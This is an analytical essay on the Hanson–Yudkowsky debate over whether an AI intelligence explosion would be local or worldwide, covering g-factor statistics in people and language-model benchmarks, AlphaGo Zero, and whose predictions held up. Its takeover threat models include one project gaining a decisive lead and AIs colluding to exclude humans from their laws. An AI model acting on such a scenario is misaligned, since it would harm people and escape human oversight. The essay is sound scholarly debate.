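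Hanson gives his reason in *Irreducible Detail* (2014), where he lists fields in which general theories leave most of the detail unexplained. No general method breaks every code, for example, so codebreakers have to know many specific things about codes. Economists can say that innovation drives growth, but they can't easily predict the next invention. Ecologists understand natural selection but can't deduce which species live in a particular forest. Hanson adds intelligence to the list, arguing that brains and ordinary software both work by combining many tools that are "not-fully-general".

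These examples show that a short theory can't replace detailed knowledge, but they leave open whether a general process could acquire it. Natural selection is a simple process that works in every forest, and it produced the detail that ecologists find so hard to predict. A general method of learning might likewise fill a mind with thousands of specialised tools. The disagreement is then about how much data, computing power and time such a method would need, and whether one project could obtain them.

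### How large the insights would have to be

In "What Core Argument?" (10 December 2008), Hanson estimated that a foom would require an AI's capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which he put at sixty doublings. (Twenty orders of magnitude is closer to 66 doublings.) Yudkowsky said this did not sound right. He expected programmers to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could build molecular machines, and by more after that.

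Hanson and Yudkowsky were measuring different things. Hanson meant total capacity to get things done, something like economic output. He reasoned that, with roughly ten billion people in the world, an AI would need about ten billion times one person's capacity to overpower everyone, and that it would start with far less than one person's. Yudkowsky meant how well a mind works. He thought an AI could become dangerous before it equaled the world's output, because one new technology could give it a decisive lead.

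Hanson calculated that twenty architectural insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its power by about a million. He considered this nowhere near enough. By his own measure, at least 66 such insights would be needed. Yudkowsky thought large gains were available just by correcting human faults. He guessed that thinking could go at least a thousand times faster, because scientists spend so little of their time on key insights and so much more chasing false leads and clinging to bad ideas. Hanson replied that he might notice that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

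After the live debate in June 2011, Hanson wrote that the key issue was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. If there are many such insights, and using each one requires a redesigned mind, a team that finds one could build an AI that finds the next sooner than all the other teams together. After several rounds, the AI might be so good at learning that it goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world within weeks.

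Hanson gave several reasons to think such powerful insights are rare. Studies of innovation attribute most of its value to many small improvements. Experienced AI researchers usually recognise a new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones, and most successes in AI had come when cheaper hardware made old methods practical. Yudkowsky, who disagreed, pointed to chimpanzees, human reasoning errors, and the correlations among people's test scores. Hanson thought many of the errors were a reasonable trade-off for thinking quickly and with little effort.

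In his closing statement, Yudkowsky described human intelligence as several major systems that cooperate, and compared them with the heart, which is one large organ instead of a hundred little ones spread around the body. Hanson expected thousands of parts. It is much easier to believe that one team could greatly improve five or ten systems than several thousand.

### Generality and locality

Whether an explosion would be local depends on more than the number of parts. In November 2008 Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others, including unequal resources, leaks of information, shared standards and laws against monopoly. Only one, which he called "lumpy design", is directly about how the product works. When design is lumpy, quality depends on a few crucial choices, so competitors differ more.

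A general capacity therefore makes a local explosion more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If somebody found one insight that improved every kind of thinking, and it leaked within a week, machines everywhere would improve together. A company that owned most of the world's best modules and refused to sell them might get far ahead of its competitors even if general intelligence did not exist.

Much of the debate was about whether AIs could easily share what they learned, which bears only on locality and not on whether intelligence is one capacity or many. Yudkowsky thought AIs with different designs would find sharing very hard, because each would form its own concepts, even of an apple, and so would in effect write its thoughts in a different language. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards, and that commercial programmers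 have good reason to make sharing easy.

Yudkowsky made one direct argument for generality. He doubted that anyone could build a machine that did biological research as people do but could not learn other jobs. He compared this to a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs, even though much of what is needed to make one product is also needed to make the others. If he was right, a project to automate one demanding job would produce a machine with much broader abilities. Chalmers's argument requires this kind of link between abilities, but Yudkowsky supported it only with an analogy.

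A writer at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came at all, would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible. The writer saw no sign that smarter creatures tend to make themselves even smarter.

Yudkowsky thought people would be in danger even if the explosion were worldwide. AIs might learn to trade improvements with one another, but they could not install those improvements in human brains, and they could easily agree to exclude people from their laws. Hanson expected AIs to keep the laws and property rights that also protected people, because AIs would need the same institutions to keep the peace among themselves.

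## Do human test scores and AI systems point to one general capacity?

Hanson thought a mind has thousands of parts and no single place to improve it. The g factor in people's test scores seems to count against this view. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in 2011, Yudkowsky cited it as a sign that intelligence is not "sliced into lots of little pieces". He called it "pretty weak evidence", but thought that researchers who believed in g were making better predictions than those who believed in multiple intelligences.

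### Why separate modules would also produce g

Hanson offered other explanations a few days later. Clever people may tend to marry each other, so their children inherit several unrelated advantages together. Abilities may complement one another, as when reading well makes it easier to learn mathematics. Or every part of the brain may depend on some chemical resource that certain people have more of. He saw little reason to believe that people with high IQs have a feature of brain architecture that others lack.

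The chemical explanation is more compatible with the idea of one general capacity than the others are. If one resource improves every part of the brain, there is a single thing to increase, even if it has nothing to do with architecture.

In 2014 Hanson added that a g factor would appear even if the mind's modules varied independently of one another. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had made much the same point in 1916. Suppose a mind has 100 modules, and the quality of each varies from person to person by the same amount, independently of the rest. Each task uses a random 50 modules, and a person's score is the sum of the qualities of those 50. Any two tasks will share about 25 modules, half of what each uses, so scores on them will correlate at about 0.5.

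Researchers often measure g by the first principal component, the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation in scores as possible. If *K* tests all correlate at *r*, its share of the variation is

[1 + (K − 1)r] / K

For ten of Thomson's tasks, this comes to 55 per cent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual range for human tests as 40 to 60 per cent. Psychologists have also found that the g factors from quite different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. This is weaker evidence for a single underlying capacity than it sounds. In Thomson's model, the total scores on two separate sets of twenty tasks would also correlate at about 0.95, because each set draws on nearly all the modules.

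Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes them. Thomson's model produces psychometric g without any such capacity. Both Yudkowsky and Hanson should therefore expect a strong g factor, so finding one doesn't show which of them is right.

The two explanations differ on what happens when someone tries to raise the scores. If a single capacity lies behind them, increasing it improves every task. In Thomson's model, improving one module helps only half the tasks, and each of those only slightly. But small improvements add up, so a mind 1.4 standard deviations above average in all 100 modules would be about ten standard deviations above average on every task. Nobody is likely to be born with such a mind, since independent strengths and weaknesses mostly cancel out. Engineers could try to build one, though they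 would have to improve every module. Separate modules therefore don't prevent machines from far exceeding human ability, and Hanson never said they did, but they do make it harder for one small project to get there first.

### The common factor in AI models

Researchers have recently applied the same statistics to AI, with language models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of mental tests. Krakauer collected published scores for models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen models had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation, far more than it does in people.

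Larger samples give similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in creative work. Across 83 models and six creative fields, one factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation, and leaving out story-writing hardly changed the figure.

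Thomson's model can reproduce these numbers too, if the tasks overlap more. The last column of the table shows how many of the 100 modules each task would have to use.

| Source | Tests | Share of variation in the first factor | Modules per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson's model, as above | 10 | 55% | 50 |
| Krakauer | 5 | 90% | about 88 |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | 5 | 77% | about 71 |
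| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | 75% | about 72 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 6 | 81.5% | about 78 |

Hanson could accept these figures, since he thought most mental tasks need many modules. But if every task used 88 of 100 modules, improving any one module would help with nearly every task, so a mind made of separate modules would still be quite general.

A simpler explanation is that the modules of AI models don't vary independently. A company with more money can give its model more text, code and computing power, and so improve all its abilities at once. Similarly, rich countries tend to have better roads, hospitals and orchestras than poor ones, but this doesn't show that roads and orchestras depend on the same mechanism.

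Time has a similar effect, because later models are better at almost everything. Krakauer found that release date alone accounts for 47 to 72 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. When he removed this trend, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. So release date doesn't fully explain the common factor. But models released in the same month can differ enormously in budget, and his adjustment doesn't account for that.

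Krakauer also subtracts the common factor to look for specialisation beneath it. He finds that competition mathematics and graduate science are still correlated at 0.59, and arithmetic and programming at 0.53. Most of the other correlations are negative, which he takes as a sign that the common factor was hiding trade-offs between skills. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because his five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the common factor, so what is left of each model's scores after the subtraction must add up to about zero. That forces the correlations among the five to average about −0.25, and his average is −0.24. The two positively correlated pairs are better evidence of specialisation, since the subtraction doesn't determine which benchmarks end up correlated.

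Krakauer suggests that the general factor is now weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Four models are far too few to support this, as he acknowledges. Random scores for four models would often give a figure as high as 64 per cent.

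Other analyses find more than one factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variation, but up to three are larger than chance would produce. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) retains five factors. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor, but scores on two knowledge-heavy benchmarks are more closely related than this factor can explain. Human test scores also usually show a broad factor with several narrower ones beneath it.

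### What a single score leaves out

A common factor describes only the tests that go into it. Haznitrama and colleagues therefore gave ten leading models from 2025 tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. People scored 0.96 out of 1 on the easy version with pictures and 0.88 on the hard one. The models' scores with pictures ranged from 0 to 1. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a written description that added no new information.

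People and models also had difficulty with different parts of the test. People had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, while the models were given the full list of moves and often failed to use it. On the written versions of all three tests in the study, the best models equalled or beat the human volunteers. One overall score would hide both the models' strength with text and their weakness with pictures, much as a single figure for Deep Blue would.

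The writer Scott Alexander nevertheless defends treating intelligence as one broad thing, in machines as well as people. He compares it to physical strength, a useful idea because people who are strong in one way tend to be strong in others. Similarly, mathematics and verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, correlate at 0.72. For AI, he relies on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power keep beating attempts to build human understanding into a program. Alexander thinks that if more computing power and data improve nearly every ability, it makes sense to have one word for what improves.

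*contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* answers with an imaginary "football quotient", which averages dribbling, shooting and other skills. The quotient would predict a lot, perhaps even success at basketball, but two players with the same score could be good at different things. The essay attributes g in people largely to their common design, since nearly everyone has vision, language and long-term memory. An AI system can lack one of these. GPT-4, the leading model when the essay appeared, might have passed a law exam, but without long-term memory it could not have represented a client over several meetings.

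One reader replied that this objection was getting weaker, because recent abilities had come mostly from larger models and more data, and rarely from new components. The reader suggested that the amount of computation might be to AI systems roughly what g is to people. The suggestion fits the factor studies well and resembles Hanson's idea of a chemical resource that serves the whole brain.

If it is right, a designer could raise many abilities together by increasing computing power, as the argument for breadth requires. But any company with enough money can buy computing power, so it would give a small project no special advantage. A general factor of this kind therefore makes a worldwide intelligence explosion more plausible than a local one.

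### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to their debate in October 2017, after Google's DeepMind laboratory announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Given the rules but no human games, it learned by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in three days. It was also simpler than its predecessor, using one neural network instead of two.

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. The program got better when DeepMind discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. He had understood Hanson to hold that such knowledge, along with parts from many specialised companies, would prevent rapid gains by a single laboratory. Yet Go programs, which had never come close to beating a professional, became far better than any human in about two years, without even improving their own design.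 Yudkowsky admitted he had not foreseen this either, and had lost money betting against it.

Hanson regarded AlphaGo Zero as one more simple, general tool. Computer scientists already had many of these, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, and each gives superhuman performance on certain tasks. He had claimed that broad abilities require complicated combinations of tools, not that people had found every tool, and he thought one more was hardly evidence either way. He estimated that human-level AI might be centuries away at past rates of progress.

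Go is an unusually favourable case for learning without human knowledge. A computer can simulate the game perfectly and play millions of games, and the rules determine who has won. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system, and suggested that Hanson might now argue that the real world contains facts that are hard to learn by thinking alone. Medicine and politics do seem to involve such facts. Even in the video game StarCraft II, which has hidden information and many more possible moves than Go, DeepMind's program began by imitating human players.

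Hanson also said that better evidence would show how complex the strongest broad systems are. At the time, the human brain was arguably the only example of such a system, but large language models have since provided another.

### Whose predictions held up

Language models have a fairly simple design, repeated many times, and an enormous amount of learned content. Yudkowsky expected the simple design but not the amount of learned content, while Hanson expected the reverse.

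No leading language model depends on Cyc, the hand-entered database of common sense that Hanson praised, and all of them can do far more than it can. Hanson also dismissed as fantasy the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Developers using that approach have come much closer than he thought possible, and far sooner than the centuries he estimated.

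But people wrote most of the data. Hanson had said that a machine would need large parts of humanity's accumulated knowledge, and language models do absorb a large part of it. He was wrong about how they would acquire it. Yudkowsky was right that a general learning method could acquire content without anyone entering it by hand, but he had expected a good mind to need much less content from people.

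Yudkowsky was also wrong about computing power. In his 2011 debate with Hanson, he imagined that the first AI that really worked would run on a 2 GHz processor, an ordinary chip for a home computer at the time, and do small experiments on its own thinking. Hanson predicted that the broad abilities of future machines would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", and only slightly from new architecture. That describes language models quite well, although new architecture mattered more than he predicted. Most of them use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It made much better use of the available computing power than earlier designs.

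Yudkowsky doubted that AIs with different designs could exchange improvements, while Hanson expected designs to converge on common standards. Hanson was right about methods, since designs converged on the transformer, and a better transformer can help with text, images and speech alike. Yudkowsky was partly right about what models learn, which is harder to transfer. Developers can train one model on another's answers, but they can't simply copy a skill from one language model into another with a different design.

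Yudkowsky has since said that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own position was, because models such as GPT-3 were simpler and generalised more widely than he had expected. He did predict in 2008 that a machine able to do one demanding human job could learn many others. But it is much harder to find a clear prediction in the debate that a simple design would be enough.

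So far, no project has left the others far behind, as a local explosion would require. Krakauer rescales his common factor so that the weakest of his nineteen models scores 0 and the strongest 100. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and R1, released four months later by the Chinese company DeepSeek, both score 100. The benchmarks may be too easy to separate the two, but the scores show that a rival could quickly match most of the gains from a new way of training models to reason. This favours Hanson but is not decisive, because Yudkowsky expected the real foom only once an AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do, and people still did most of the work of designing both models.

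*Foom & Doom 1*, a later defence of local takeoff, argues that language models are the wrong place to look for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which researchers have yet to discover. It predicts that when they do, a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will appear suddenly in an unprepared world. The essay offers the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. The brain shows that a mind can learn a great many things from far less text than a language model reads, but not that the method is simple, or that one project would find all of it before its rivals found any.
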